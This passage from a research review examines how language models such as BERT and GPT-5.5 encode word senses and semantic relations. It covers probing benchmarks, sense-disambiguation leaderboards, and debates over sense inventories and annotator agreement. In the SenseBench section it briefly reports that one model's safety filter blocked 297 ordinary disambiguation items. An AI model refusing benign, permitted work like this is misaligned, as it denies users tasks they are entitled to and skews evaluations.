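N is the number of prompts, and rank(i) is the position of the recorded answer to prompt i. If the answers to three prompts are in positions 1, 4 and 20, P@1 is 1/3, P@10 is 2/3 and MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3 ≈ 0.43. The tables here give both measures multiplied by 100. When a prompt has several good answers, P@10 penalizes a model less than P@1 does for ranking another one first, but it still counts only the recorded answer.

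| Source | Core facts | Core P@10 | Core MRR | Full facts | Full P@10 | Full MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 1,757 | 69.1 | 43.5 | 41,237 | 24.3 | 13.3 |
| Wikidata | 136 | 49.3 | 27.6 | 7,222 | 18.8 | 9.7 |
| ConceptNet | 1,032 | 43.5 | 23.4 | 3,541 | 18.1 | 9.2 |
| All | 2,925 | 59.1 | 35.6 | 52,000 | 23.1 | 12.6 |

A random ranking would have a P@10 of about 0.2 on the core set, so BERT has much of the relevant information. But the overall figures mainly reflect WordNet's relations, which make up 60% of the core set and 79% of the full set. Hypernyms alone account for 44% of the core set. ConceptNet, the source closest to what people usually mean by common sense, has the lowest scores and supplies only 7% of the full set.

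Loureiro and Jorge find that BERT does best on part-whole relations and worst on ConceptNet relations such as Desires and ReceivesAction (what people do to a thing). The table gives P@10 on the core set for the standard set-up and for a version without glosses.

| Relation | Facts | With glosses | Without glosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of (WordNet) | 145 | 80.7 | 49.7 |
| PartOf (ConceptNet) | 33 | 75.8 | 63.6 |
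| AtLocation | 328 | 47.0 | 33.5 |
| UsedFor | 162 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| HasSubevent | 57 | 19.3 | 17.5 |
| Desires | 13 | 23.1 | 7.7 |
| ReceivesAction | 19 | 10.5 | 36.8 |

The scores for Desires and ReceivesAction are too unstable to support many conclusions. BERT gets two of the 19 ReceivesAction facts right with glosses and seven without them. HasSubevent, which relates an activity to its steps, is better evidence of a real weakness because it has more facts and scores low in both versions. Some of the contrast with part-whole relations may come from the number of possible answers. A jaw is part of only a few larger things, whereas a mouse can desire many things and the record lists only one of them.

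### Nearest neighbours against prompts

Like Dufter and colleagues, Loureiro and Jorge compared the cloze prompts with a method that ignores the relation. This method ranks all synsets by how close their vectors are to the queried sense's vector, so it gives the same answers for what a pen is for and what it is made of. They left out the prepended glosses to make the comparison fair. The table shows P@10 on the core set for two kinds of sense vector, LMMS and ARES.

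| Method | WordNet | Wikidata | ConceptNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, LMMS | 63.2 | 34.6 | 17.4 | 45.7 |
| Cloze prompts, LMMS | 49.6 | 37.5 | 36.1 | 44.3 |
| Nearest neighbours, ARES | 58.9 | 36.8 | 20.5 | 44.3 |
| Cloze prompts, ARES | 47.0 | 39.0 | 36.1 | 42.7 |

On WordNet's relations, the simpler nearest-neighbour method scores 12 to 14 points higher than the prompts. Hypernyms and antonyms have meanings close to that of the queried word, so searching only for similar meanings will often find them. Nearest neighbours also beat the prompts with ARES vectors, which, unlike some LMMS vectors, aren't inferred from WordNet's hypernyms, so any advantage LMMS gains from those hypernyms doesn't fully explain the result. A high score on WordNet's relations is therefore weak evidence that BERT encodes which relation holds between two concepts.

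The prompts do about twice as well as nearest neighbours on ConceptNet, so the wording of the relation must help, though it is less clear how. "A pen is used for ___" calls for an activity, while the nearest neighbours of a pen are mostly other objects. BERT could gain a large advantage by predicting an activity, even without knowing which one goes with pens. Dufter and colleagues removed this advantage by limiting the candidates to the right type, and their static vectors then did slightly better than BERT. Applying the same restriction to SenseLAMA would show how much of the lead on ConceptNet comes from knowing particular facts.

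### Answers in the glosses

A gloss specifies which sense a prompt is about, but it may also contain the answer. A dictionary definition usually names a more general concept and then adds what distinguishes the word, so the gloss for the animal "mouse" mentions rodents. Loureiro and Jorge measured how much glosses help. In the table, "with gloss" means they both prepended the gloss and averaged its vector into the sense vectors. The scores are MRR on the core set.

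| Prompt | WordNet | Wikidata | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word, no gloss | 19.7 | 17.3 | 16.5 |
| Sense token, no gloss | 26.5 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| Ordinary word, with gloss | 40.8 | 29.8 | 23.2 |
| Sense token, with gloss | 43.4 | 27.6 | 23.4 |

Sense tokens help when there is no gloss, especially on WordNet. If BERT is given a gloss, an ordinary word in the prompt works almost as well as a sense token, and better on Wikidata. Sense tokens are then useful mainly as possible answers.

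Glosses raise BERT's MRR from 22.7 to 40.8 for hypernyms and from 22.9 to 50.2 for WordNet's part-whole relation, but only from 44.4 to 50.1 for antonyms. Definitions often name the kind of thing or the whole that a part belongs to, and less often an opposite. Identifying the sense should help with every relation, so the uneven gains suggest that BERT also copies some answers from the gloss. Rescoring only the facts whose answer doesn't appear in the gloss would show how many answers it copies.

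Nobody checked by hand the senses that the program chose for the ConceptNet facts. Each fact contains two labelled concepts, so if the program were right 90% of the time and its errors were independent, both labels would be right in only 81% of facts. A model that gave the correct answer to the other 19% would usually be marked wrong, which could explain part of the low scores on ConceptNet.

Loureiro and Jorge also used SynBERT to propose new facts. They replaced the first concept in each ConceptNet sentence with others that share its hypernym, and kept the answers that scored above a threshold. This produced 23,088 facts that were not in their sources, but the paper doesn't report how many of them are true.

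### Hypernyms and the wording of the prompt

In studies that test only hypernyms, results depend heavily on details of the prompt. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) reviews the early ones. Ettinger (2020) found a correct hypernym among BERT's first five answers for all 18 nouns in her test, and as its first answer for about 40%. Ravichander and colleagues (2020) used 576 nouns with only one sense. BERT was right for 68% of them in the singular ("a robin is a bird") but only 44% in the plural ("robins are birds"), although the relation is the same. According to *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* (2023), Ravichander and colleagues thought BERT might be relying on memorised words rather than systematic knowledge.

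Even the choice between "a" and "an" in a prompt can affect the answer. BERT completes "a hammer is a ___" with words like "tool" and "weapon", and "a hammer is an ___" with "object" and "instrument". Ravichander and colleagues always used the article that fitted the right answer, so "a moth is an ___" gave BERT a clue to "insect". According to *RaTE* (2023), Hanna and Mareček (2021) found that "is a ___" works better than "is a type of ___" on one set of nouns. SenseLAMA uses "is a type of ___" for WordNet's hypernyms, so it may underestimate BERT's knowledge of them.

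Hanna and Mareček also tried to make the sense clear by adding a SemCor sentence that used the word in the right sense. Accuracy fell by about five points, possibly because the extra sentence introduced distracting words, much like the misleading words in Kassner and Schütze's experiment.

Cao and colleagues avoided ambiguity by accepting an answer that was correct for any sense of the word, so both "fruit" and "color" counted for "orange". They combined the results for "a" and "an" and tested six relations with 10,507 prompts, which they also gave to 48 people. The people's most common answer was right for 90% of antonym prompts and for 54–75% on the other relations. The best models reached 57% on antonyms and mostly around 30% on the other relations. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did better than the much smaller BERT on hypernyms but worse on hyponyms, the more specific kinds of a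 thing.

WordNet's gaps make all these scores somewhat too low. For example, both people and models answered that a professor is part of a university, and the scoring counted this as wrong. About 12% of people's answers were not in WordNet's lists for any of the six relations. But the gaps affect both groups, so they can't easily explain a difference this large. The models also confused relations more often than people did. Of 30 ordered pairs of relations, people distinguished about 21 on average and the best model about 12.

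Relations outside the usual six raise the same issues. *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Semantic Attributes and their Values* (Beloucif and Biemann, 2021) tested whether models connect adjectives with what they measure, such as "heavy" with weight. BERT easily completed "Gold, ___ and iron" with other metals. But when the prompt said that a city "is denser, thus it has more ___", BERT often predicted vegetation or forests, where Beloucif and Biemann expected "inhabitants" or "people", and the answers changed from city to city. Forests can be dense too, so these answers may partly reflect the ambiguity that SynBERT was meant to remove. The test had 120 sentences and compared the models with a single person.

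### Is the hypernym relation transitive for a model?

If a humanoid is an automaton and an automaton is an artifact, then a humanoid is an artifact. Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, tested whether BERT's vectors reflect this rule. They chose three senses A, B and C from one chain of hypernyms in WordNet and computed a vector for each from its example sentence. They represented each pair of senses by joining its two vectors end to end. Their probe labels a new pair "is a" or "is not a" by copying the label of the closest pair in the training data.

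The probe classified 72.6% of pairs correctly in a test set with equal numbers of true and false pairs. It recognised 65.2% of the true pairs, which implies that it rejected about 80% of the false ones. When it was right about both (A, B) and (B, C), it was right about (A, C) 82.4% of the time, compared with 66.2% for all (A, C) pairs. Lin and Ng conclude that BERT doesn't fully obey transitivity.

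Even 82.4% may be too generous. The squared distance between two pairs is

d² = ‖first − first′‖² + ‖second − second′‖²

This formula never compares the two words within a pair, so a pair can be close to the true pairs just because its first word is specific and its second is general. The pair (humanoid, artifact) takes its first word from (humanoid, automaton) and its second from (automaton, artifact), so a probe that accepts those two pairs will tend to accept (humanoid, artifact) without representing the rule.

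The problem is easiest to see with a linear probe on joined vectors. Its score is the sum of one part for each word, so

score(dog, animal) + score(chair, furniture) = score(dog, furniture) + score(chair, animal)

Whatever the weights are, such a probe can't accept both true pairs and reject both false ones.

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, use a probe that multiplies the two vectors instead. For words with vectors w and v, the score of relation r is

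z(r) = wᵀ W(r) v

where W(r) is a matrix that the probe learns. With two invented numbers per word, let "dog" and "animal" both be (1, 0), "chair" and "furniture" both (0, 1), and W(r) the identity matrix. The two true pairs then score 1 and the two false ones 0.

Cao and colleagues also point out that Lin and Ng's training data contained indirect pairs like (A, C), so the probe could learn what such pairs look like. They train their probe only on direct pairs, like robin and bird, and test it on indirect ones, like robin and animal. No word occurs in both training and test data. This precaution matters because Ravichander and colleagues' classifier had scored over 90% when the first word of each pair had appeared in training and under 60% when neither word had. Cao and colleagues also subtract the score of a probe trained on random vectors from their probe's score.

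They applied this to noun uses in SemCor, with masked models, left-to-right models and diffusion models, which produce text by repeatedly refining a whole passage. Hypernyms, hyponyms, parts and wholes each occupied a fairly distinct region around a word. The relations' logical properties, including transitivity and reversal when the words are swapped, were reflected only moderately well in the vectors. Results were worse for synonyms and antonyms, even though antonyms had been the easiest relation in the 2024 prompts. A prompt lets the model draw on familiar word pairs such as "day" and "night", whereas the 2026 probe has to find a pattern that carries over to new words. The probe also had only 137 pairs of antonym senses to learn from.

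### Relations in newer models

Proietti and Lenci (2025) looked for a single direction in Llama 2's vectors that leads from a part to its whole. Cao and colleagues report that Proietti and Lenci found one only within certain categories, such as vehicles and mammals. The model may store part-whole facts separately for each kind of thing, or it may not represent the relation as a simple direction.

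Models that generate text can list hypernyms of any length, so they avoid LAMA's restriction to single tokens. *TaxoLLaMA* (2024) describes a model fine-tuned on WordNet to do this. Its training data cover nouns and verbs, and it reached an MRR of 54.4 in English, according to *Inferring Adjective Hypernyms with Language Models* (2025). When the developers had the model add WordNet's sense codes to its answers to identify the senses, it attached the same number to every hypernym and its scores fell. SynBERT avoids this failure because each sense is a separate token with its own vector.

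Recent work often builds on simple commonsense relations instead of testing them directly. *It Depends* (2025) uses facts about what can fly, swim or climb trees to build questions with ambiguous references, and tests models including GPT-4o on them. The researchers checked that wrong candidates lacked the property by asking another model, GPT-4.1-nano, and reviewing the entries by hand. They cite a 2024 finding by Bian and colleagues that language models often fail to apply commonsense knowledge when a question calls for it. A model can therefore answer correctly that penguins don't fly but fail to use that fact when another question requires it, and a cloze test of the fact alone can't detect this failure.

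None of these studies tests the leading models of 2026 on SenseLAMA. Outside researchers lack access to those models' input vectors, so they would have to specify the sense in words, most obviously with a definition. They would then need to remove the questions whose answers appear in the definition.

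## Asking language models to choose from listed senses

A language model that follows instructions can take the disambiguation test directly. The prompt contains the sentence and a numbered list of WordNet's senses for the word, and the model returns a number. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an article about an English village, where an old stone church stands "amid the fields". WordNet has 17 noun senses of "field", and the correct one here is number 1, cleared and usually enclosed land. The others include a battlefield (number 2) and an open plain (number 9).

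In this method, the model chooses a sense itself, using all its layers, whereas a centroid probe makes the choice outside the model from a single layer's vector. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can use the distinction between senses when prompted, which a successful probe does not show. The method needs no labelled examples. It also needs no access to the model's vectors, so researchers can test systems they can reach only through a chat window.

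### What the list supplies

Listing a word's senses in the prompt gives the model much of the knowledge that the test seems to measure. A model that had never learned that "field" can mean a battlefield would find that sense in the list. Similarly, a reader told that the invented word "blicket" means either a kind of boat or a kind of soup could choose the right sense in "She ate a bowl of blicket". A high score may therefore come from understanding the sentence and the definitions, with little prior knowledge of the word.

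Researchers could measure how much a model's score depends on knowledge of the ambiguous word by replacing that word with an invented one and keeping the list of definitions. If a model scored 95% with the real word and 85% with the invented one, only ten percentage points would depend on what it knew about the word.

The list also shows the model how finely to divide the word's meanings and implies that one option is right. The model doesn't have to find the ambiguous words or detect a missing sense. Philippov and colleagues therefore describe their scores as upper bounds on what the same models would achieve without a list. A single number also can't show that two senses are equally plausible, so Gehring and Roth collected ratings instead.

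### GPT-4o, specialised systems and a human expert

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (2025), Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues tested sixteen models, including the leading systems of early 2025. They used a version of the standard test sets that Maru and colleagues corrected in 2022, which has 4,917 instances and leaves out SemEval-2007 and all words with only one sense.

Their prompt asked for the text of the right definition instead of its number. A program then compared the answer with each candidate definition d and chose the one with the greatest overlap:

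overlap(d) = (number of words d shares with the answer) / (number of words in d)

In a sample the researchers checked by hand, this matched the model's intended choice more than 99.9% of the time. The table gives F1 scores for prompts without worked examples, including scores on 42D (rare senses) and hardEN (instances earlier systems got wrong). ConSeC and ESCHER are specialised systems that learned from labelled text to choose between definitions.

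| System | Corrected standard tests | 42D | hardEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 76.8 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.9 | 74.6 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 81.4 | 71.3 | 37.8 |
| ConSeC | 83.0 | 56.6 | 7.4 |
| ESCHER | 81.6 | 58.9 | 0.0 |

With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 83.2 on the standard tests, matching the best specialised system without any training for the task. The two kinds of system fail on different items. When Meconi and colleagues left out the hardEN instances, ConSeC scored 88.5 and GPT-4o 85.0. GPT-4o's lead on hardEN partly results from how that set was built, but its 20-point lead on 42D suggests that it handles unusual senses much better.

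GPT-4o still performed well below human level. On 400 randomly chosen items, an expert in word meaning scored 91.25 (35 errors) and GPT-4o scored 82.5 (70 errors). A second expert, who didn't know which errors came from the model, classed 25 of GPT-4o's errors as serious but only 2 of the human's. The others were borderline choices between close senses. If borderline errors counted as correct, GPT-4o would score 93.75 and the human 99.5, so fine distinctions explain only part of the gap. In one gross misreading, a stranger "started to cross the street" and GPT-4o chose the sense of "start" that means jumping in surprise.

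The standard tests are public, so GPT-4o might have seen the answers in training. To check this, Meconi and colleagues labelled 5,549 new instances in sentences from news sources. GPT-4o scored 84.3 and ConSeC 82.2, so memorised answers can't explain the model's result. Prompt wording is a larger source of uncertainty, as the best and worst of twenty versions differed by about five points on average.

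They also removed the list and asked two models to explain the word freely. An expert accepted 96% of GPT-4o's explanations on the standard data. GPT-4o therefore has far more information about these words than the prompt supplies. The 96% isn't comparable with its score of 82.3, because an explanation of "country" can be good without settling whether the word refers to a state or its people, whereas choosing from the list requires that distinction. The expert accepted about 90% when the task was to write a dictionary definition, a stricter test.

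*RoDEval* (2025) tested five models and attributed their wrong choices to incomplete knowledge of a word's senses rather than to overlooking the correct option. If so, showing a model the definition doesn't fully make up for its never having learned the sense.

### How lexicographers corrected the test

When models score above 90%, a few per cent of wrong labels can change which model ranks first. Philippov and colleagues therefore built lexEN, a further correction of Maru and colleagues' test. To find doubtful labels without rechecking all 4,917, they compared the labels with the answers of eight variants of GPT-5.5. They flagged 363 items for review because at least six variants gave an answer that differed from the label.

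Three professional lexicographers then reviewed the flagged items independently. They saw the text and all the candidate senses, and could answer that none was suitable. They didn't see the existing label or the models' answers, but the screen highlighted senses that earlier annotators or automatic systems had marked as plausible, without identifying the source. This may have influenced some choices.

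Their choices became labels under a rule fixed in advance. If two of the three chose the same sense, it became the label. If at least two said they couldn't answer, or no two agreed on a sense, the item was dropped from the test.

| Outcome of the review | Items |
|---|---|
| All three chose the same sense | 124 |
| Two of the three chose the same sense | 183 |
| Removed because at least two could not answer | 27 |
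| Removed because no two agreed | 29 |

lexEN's 4,861 items consist of the 307 that remained after review and the 4,554 that nobody reviewed. For 211 of the 307, the lexicographers chose a different sense from the old label. One of these is the church among the fields, where the old label was the open plain sense.

This procedure can find an error only where GPT-5.5 disagreed with the label. If GPT-5.5 and an annotator made the same mistake, the wrong label stayed and GPT-5.5's answer was counted as correct. Philippov and colleagues estimated how many errors remain by comparing the unreviewed labels with the answers of five other model families. All five disagreed with the label on 16 items, and at least four disagreed on 51 (1.1%). The estimate is rough, since the other families may make the same mistakes as GPT-5.5.

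### Scores and costs in 2026

SenseBench, the accompanying leaderboard, covers 57 models. Its main prompt includes the five sentences before the target sentence and the one after it. For each sense, the prompt lists the definition, up to six synonyms and up to two example sentences. The table shows some of the models at their best settings, with the cost of labelling a million words.

| System | Accuracy | Cost per million |
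|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | $10,700 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2% | $14,555 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | $7,227 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.4% | $368 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.4% | $1,984 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.6% | $1,062 |
| ConSeC | 84.9% | – |
| Phi 4 Mini | 64.0% | $5.80 |
| Most-frequent-sense baseline | 61.6% | – |

The runs with published dates took place in June and July 2026, so the results don't cover models released since then. Part of the rise from GPT-4o's 82.3 comes from the corrected labels, since GPT-5.5 scores 91.8 with the earlier labels. Claude Fable 5's safety filter blocked 297 items, mostly from two documents, and its result includes Claude Opus 4.8's answers to those items. On the items it answered itself, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.3%.

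The order of the top three is uncertain. GPT-5.5 leads Claude Fable 5 by about 19 items. When Philippov and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test items at random and recalculated the difference, the 95% interval ran from 0.14 points in Claude's favour to 0.95 in GPT-5.5's, so the lead could be due to the choice of items. GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini was also not statistically significant after they corrected for making three comparisons.

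The leading models differ much more in cost than in accuracy. The most expensive model in the table costs about 2,500 times as much as the cheapest. Gemma 4 31B reaches 92.4% with its reasoning mode switched off and costs $35 per million words. At these prices, labelling 100 million words would cost about $1.07 million with GPT-5.5 and $3,500 with Gemma. Moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raises the strongest model's accuracy only from 95.0% to 95.6%, for about twice the price, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano gains seven points from more reasoning.

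The contents of the prompt also affect scores somewhat. With a shorter prompt that omits the surrounding sentences and the synonyms, GPT-5.5 scores one point lower and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 2.4 points lower. The shorter prompt still contains the definitions, so this comparison doesn't show how much the scores depend on them. In tests on two Gemma models, adding the surrounding sentences helped more than any other single addition.

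### Shuffling the list

SenseBench normally lists the most common sense first, so a model could score higher by favoring the first option. Philippov and colleagues tested this by shuffling the senses and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.

| System | Common senses first | Random order | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.25% | 95.15% | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.92% | 94.53% | −0.39 |
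| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.57% | 93.81% | −0.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.16% | 94.20% | +0.04 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.38% | 93.44% | +0.06 |
| Always choosing the first option | 61.6% | 25.2% | −36.4 |

The five models lost 0.23 points on average, and only Claude Opus 4.8's loss was clearly larger than chance would explain. The models chose the first option about 58% of the time when the common senses came first and about 23% when the order was random, so their choices evidently moved with the senses.

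The order of the definitions matters more for weaker models. When Meconi and colleagues shuffled the definitions, GPT-4o lost one point, but the smallest Llama model, with a billion parameters, fell from 56.3 to 40.4. Much of its original score must have come from choosing early definitions.

The test rules out a simple preference for certain positions in the list. A model may still favour common senses wherever they appear, because it can learn from its training text which senses are common. But that preference can't explain the highest scores, since always choosing the most common sense gives only 61.6%.

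Accuracy also hides some instability, because gains and losses largely cancelled out. The models chose the same sense in both orders on about 96% of the 4,861 items and changed their answers on roughly 190, which is considerable for a model with about 240 errors in total. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs, and repeating the test with the same order would show how many.

### Judging two uses without a list

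Word-in-Context (WiC), the task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, provides no list of senses, so the model has to decide how different two uses must be to count as different meanings. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) added a list of senses to the prompt to test whether its absence makes the task harder.

They used six open models, a larger and a smaller one from each of the Llama 3, DeepSeek and Mistral families. They made 2,798 sentence pairs from CoarseWSD-20 to test clearly distinct senses, and 1,185 pairs from WordNet's example sentences to test fine distinctions. In each set, half or almost exactly half of the pairs used the target word in the same sense. The table shows the models' mean accuracy, with and without a request to reason before answering.

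| Prompt | Coarse, reasoning | Coarse, no reasoning | Fine, reasoning | Fine, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences only | 78.5% | 74.9% | 66.8% | 67.7% |
| Two sentences and listed senses | 84.9% | 81.0% | 71.4% | 71.9% |

Listing the senses raised mean accuracy by four to six points in every column, but the effect differed between models. On the coarse pairs with reasoning, the larger Llama model improved from 85.9% to 95.3%, while the smaller Mistral model fell from 73.0% to 61.5%. Reasoning helped only on the coarse pairs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that when a model explains its answer on fine distinctions, it may give too much weight to small differences between the sentences.

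The same models averaged 92.7% when they chose a coarse sense for a single sentence. Zhou and colleagues take the gap between this and 84.9% as evidence that comparing two uses adds difficulty of its own. But a comparison involves two choices, and either can go wrong. If a word has two senses and a model identifies each use correctly with probability p, it judges the pair correctly when both choices are right or both are wrong:

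P(correct) = p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 0.927 this gives 86.5%, close to the observed 84.9%. When applied to each model separately, the formula predicts a score about equal to or below the actual one for five of the six. Only the smaller Mistral model does much worse than predicted. When Zhou and colleagues had it choose a sense for each sentence and let a program compare the choices, its accuracy rose from 61.5% to 82.3%. Among the larger models, Mistral gained three points and the others gained little or nothing.

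The models erred more often on pairs with the same sense, which the formula doesn't predict. On the coarse pairs, with reasoning but no list, they recognised 93.5% of the pairs with different senses and only 66.4% of those with the same sense. The list raised these figures to 95.4% and 73.8%, so it mainly helped models recognise when two uses share a sense. In one error, a model distinguished a sporting or social club from a decision-making body, although both count as organised groups under the label.

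Zhou and colleagues had people review a sample to find out how many errors were of this kind. The reviewers judged each pair themselves before reading the model's reasoning.

| Reviewers' judgement | Coarse pairs | Fine pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The model was right after all | 39 | 76 |
| It misunderstood the word in at least one sentence | 54 | 19 |
| It understood both uses but gave the wrong answer | 21 | 33 |
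| Other or undecided | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 120 | 140 |

On the fine pairs, the reviewers agreed with the model on more than half of the answers marked wrong and found few real misunderstandings. On the coarse pairs, misunderstanding was the most common problem, so differences over where to divide senses can't explain all the errors there. One person reviewed most of the items, and the model's persuasive reasoning may have influenced some judgements.

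### Whether the tasks are equivalent

Hauer and Kondrak (2021), in *WiC = TSV = WSD*, argue that a method for solving either task can also solve the other. Their argument assumes that two uses of a word have the same meaning exactly when they have the same sense in the inventory. A disambiguation system can then solve Word-in-Context by labelling both sentences and comparing the labels:

same meaning in C₁ and C₂ ⇔ sense in C₁ = sense in C₂

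In the other direction, a Word-in-Context system can compare a sentence C with an example sentence for each listed sense s:

sense in C = s ⇔ same meaning in C and in the example of s

The third task in the title, target sense verification, is to determine whether a word has one given sense in a sentence. It is a step between the other two.

Hauer and Kondrak tried the second method with LIORI, a system that was right on 88.0% of Word-in-Context pairs. For each WordNet sense of a word, they wrote an artificial example stating that the word "in this context means" that sense's definition. They then chose the sense that LIORI scored highest, which was correct for 47.9% of the 455 instances in SemEval-2007.

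They count this as support because they had expected only 34%. Words in this test have about 8.5 senses, and the chance of 8.5 correct comparisons in a row is 0.88^8.5 ≈ 0.34. But the method only needs the right sense to score highest, even if some comparisons are wrong, so 34% is too low a standard. The most-frequent-sense baseline for the same test set is 54.5%. LIORI did better in the 48 cases where it accepted exactly one sense, as the theory requires, getting 38 of them right.

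The equivalence holds for a perfect system that divides meanings exactly as the inventory does, but an imperfect system may do better on one task than the other. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point, since their models do better when they are given the inventory's divisions.

The assumption behind the equivalence also requires judgements of sameness to be consistent across more than two sentences. Three sentences show how this can fail: "The bank raised its interest rates", "The bank on the corner refused my loan" and "The bank on the corner has a leaking roof". A reader might accept that "bank" means the same in the first two sentences and in the last two, but not in the first and third. No list that gives each use exactly one sense can reproduce all three judgements.

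## Sense distinctions too fine to reproduce, and wrong labels

Some lexicographers think most words can't be divided into the separate senses an inventory lists. Hanks (2000), in *Do Word Meanings Exist?*, checked 1,000 random uses of the noun "bank" in the British National Corpus and found none in which the riverside and the lender were equally plausible. Homonyms therefore cause little trouble, but many uses fit neither meaning completely. A blood bank keeps something safe, but not money, and a canoe can nudge "a bank of reeds", which isn't sloping land.

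Hanks proposes describing a word by its typical components, such as "institution", "large building", "storage" and "money" for the financial "bank". Each use activates some of these components, and none is necessary. A single use can activate components that dictionaries assign to different senses. For example, a European assembly with "very little checking power" can do little to inspect things or to hold them back. An annotator who must assign one sense of "check" here has to choose arbitrarily.

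In *I don't believe in word senses*, first published in 1997, Kilgarriff (2008) explains how lexicographers produce a dictionary's numbered senses. They collect examples of a word, sort them into groups that seem alike, work out what each group has in common and write a definition for it. Whether to lump two groups together or split them is a judgement that depends on who will use the dictionary, and often the opposite decision would have been equally valid. About 97% of the 715 uses of "handbag" in the British National Corpus refer to an ordinary handbag. The rest include handbags as weapons and "handbag" as a style of dance music. A general dictionary can leave these out, but a dictionary of 1990s music journalism would need the musical sense. Kilgarriff concludes that word senses exist only relative to a task.

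Linguists have devised tests for whether a word has one meaning or several. "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" can't mean that one brought a fish and the other a weapon, so "pike" is ambiguous. "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick" is true even if one raised the left hand and the other the right, so "hand" has one meaning that covers both. But if Ellen bought bean plants and Harry bought beans to eat, it is hard to say whether "Ellen bought some beans, and so did Harry" is acceptable. Kilgarriff objects that the tests work where intuitions are already clear and help little elsewhere.

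A sense inventory can be useful even if it isn't the only correct one. Shirt sizes divide a continuous range of bodies at arbitrary points, but a tailor can still assign them correctly if other tailors would assign the same ones. Even Hanks thinks programs can and should distinguish homonyms, and Kilgarriff accepts senses that serve a stated purpose, such as choosing between two translations. A researcher can ask whether a model's vectors reflect a distinction that WordNet's editors drew, even if other editors would have drawn it elsewhere, but the answer means little if people can't apply the distinction consistently.

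### Rating every sense

Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord (2013), in *Measuring Word Meaning in Context*, tested whether people treat WordNet's senses as separate alternatives. Annotators without special training rated every listed sense of a word in a sentence, from 1 (doesn't apply) to 5 (applies completely). In one example, a scientist writes that a justification will appear "in a separate paper which is being prepared". Three annotators gave these ratings:

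| Sense of "paper" | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Scholarly article | 5, 5, 5 |
| Essay | 3, 3, 5 |
| Medium for written communication | 5, 3, 1 |
| Newspaper or similar publication | 2, 1, 3 |
| Material made of cellulose | 4, 1, 1 |

They agree on the best sense, but each also finds at least one other sense that applies to some degree. Erk and colleagues found that this happens often and that merging senses into coarser groups doesn't remove it. For instance, merging "essay" with "scholarly article" would suit this sentence but would erase the difference in a sentence about a schoolchild's homework.

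The rating scale may encourage in-between answers, and training might have taught the annotators to distinguish the senses more sharply. Erk and colleagues avoided training because they wanted to record ordinary speakers' intuitions. The ratings weren't random, since the correlations between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.47 to 0.54 in a first round and from 0.52 to 0.72 in a second. The annotators could also treat the senses as exclusive, and for one use of "dismiss", three of eight did so by giving one sense a 5 and every other sense a 1.

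Annotators who have to choose a single sense disagree fairly often. Erk and colleagues list agreement rates of 78.6% for SemCor and 72.5% for Senseval-3. The makers of OntoNotes, another labelled corpus, regrouped senses, aiming for 90% agreement. This worked for most words, but not for some, such as "leave", even after several attempts.

### Fleiss' kappa and the contested items

Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who choose at random from a short list will often agree. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this when there are several raters:

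κ = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

P is the share of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over the items. With three raters, an item contributes 1 if all agree, 1/3 if only two agree and 0 if none do. Pe is the agreement expected by chance, Pe = Σ p(j)², where p(j) is the share of all answers in category j. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Philippov and colleagues calculated kappa for the 363 items that three lexicographers reviewed for lexEN, the corrected version of the standard tests. They then merged related WordNet senses and scored the same choices again. The merged senses come from Glite, an inventory the researchers' company developed for language learners.

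| | WordNet senses | Merged senses |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 35.5% | 63.1% |
| Average agreement between two lexicographers | 54.4% | 74.5% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.537 | 0.740 |

For the WordNet senses, Pe is only about 0.015, so kappa is (0.544 − 0.015) / (1 − 0.015) ≈ 0.537, almost the same as the raw agreement. Pe is so small because it pools the answers for all words, and a sense of "field" can never match a sense of "say". A stricter calculation estimates chance agreement from the number of candidate senses for each item, which gives 21% for WordNet senses and 37% for merged ones. By this measure, merging still raises kappa considerably, from 0.43 to 0.60.

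These numbers come from 363 items, about 7% of the test, that were under review because the outputs of most GPT-5.5 variants conflicted with their labels. The numbers therefore don't describe ordinary text, and experts would presumably agree much more often on a random sample.

Some of the disagreements concern distinctions that the text can't settle. In one item, a news report quotes a scientist with "says Ray White", and WordNet has separate senses of "say" for "express in words", "utter aloud" and "state as one's opinion". One lexicographer pointed out that the scientist might have made the statement in writing. In another item, a court finds "no evidence" that passion drove a jury. Two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of "evidence" and one chose the legal sense. Neither choice is careless, and few readers would understand the sentence differently under one sense than the other.

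### Why merging senses always raises scores

Merging senses can never lower a score. A correct answer stays correct, and an error becomes correct if the merge puts the model's answer and the label in the same group. Merging all the senses of every word would give a score of 100%.

Even random merging helps. Suppose a word has four senses and two of them are merged at random. Four senses form six pairs, and one pair is now in the same group, so on average a sixth of the confusions between senses disappear. In general, for a word with n senses in groups of sizes n(g), the share is:

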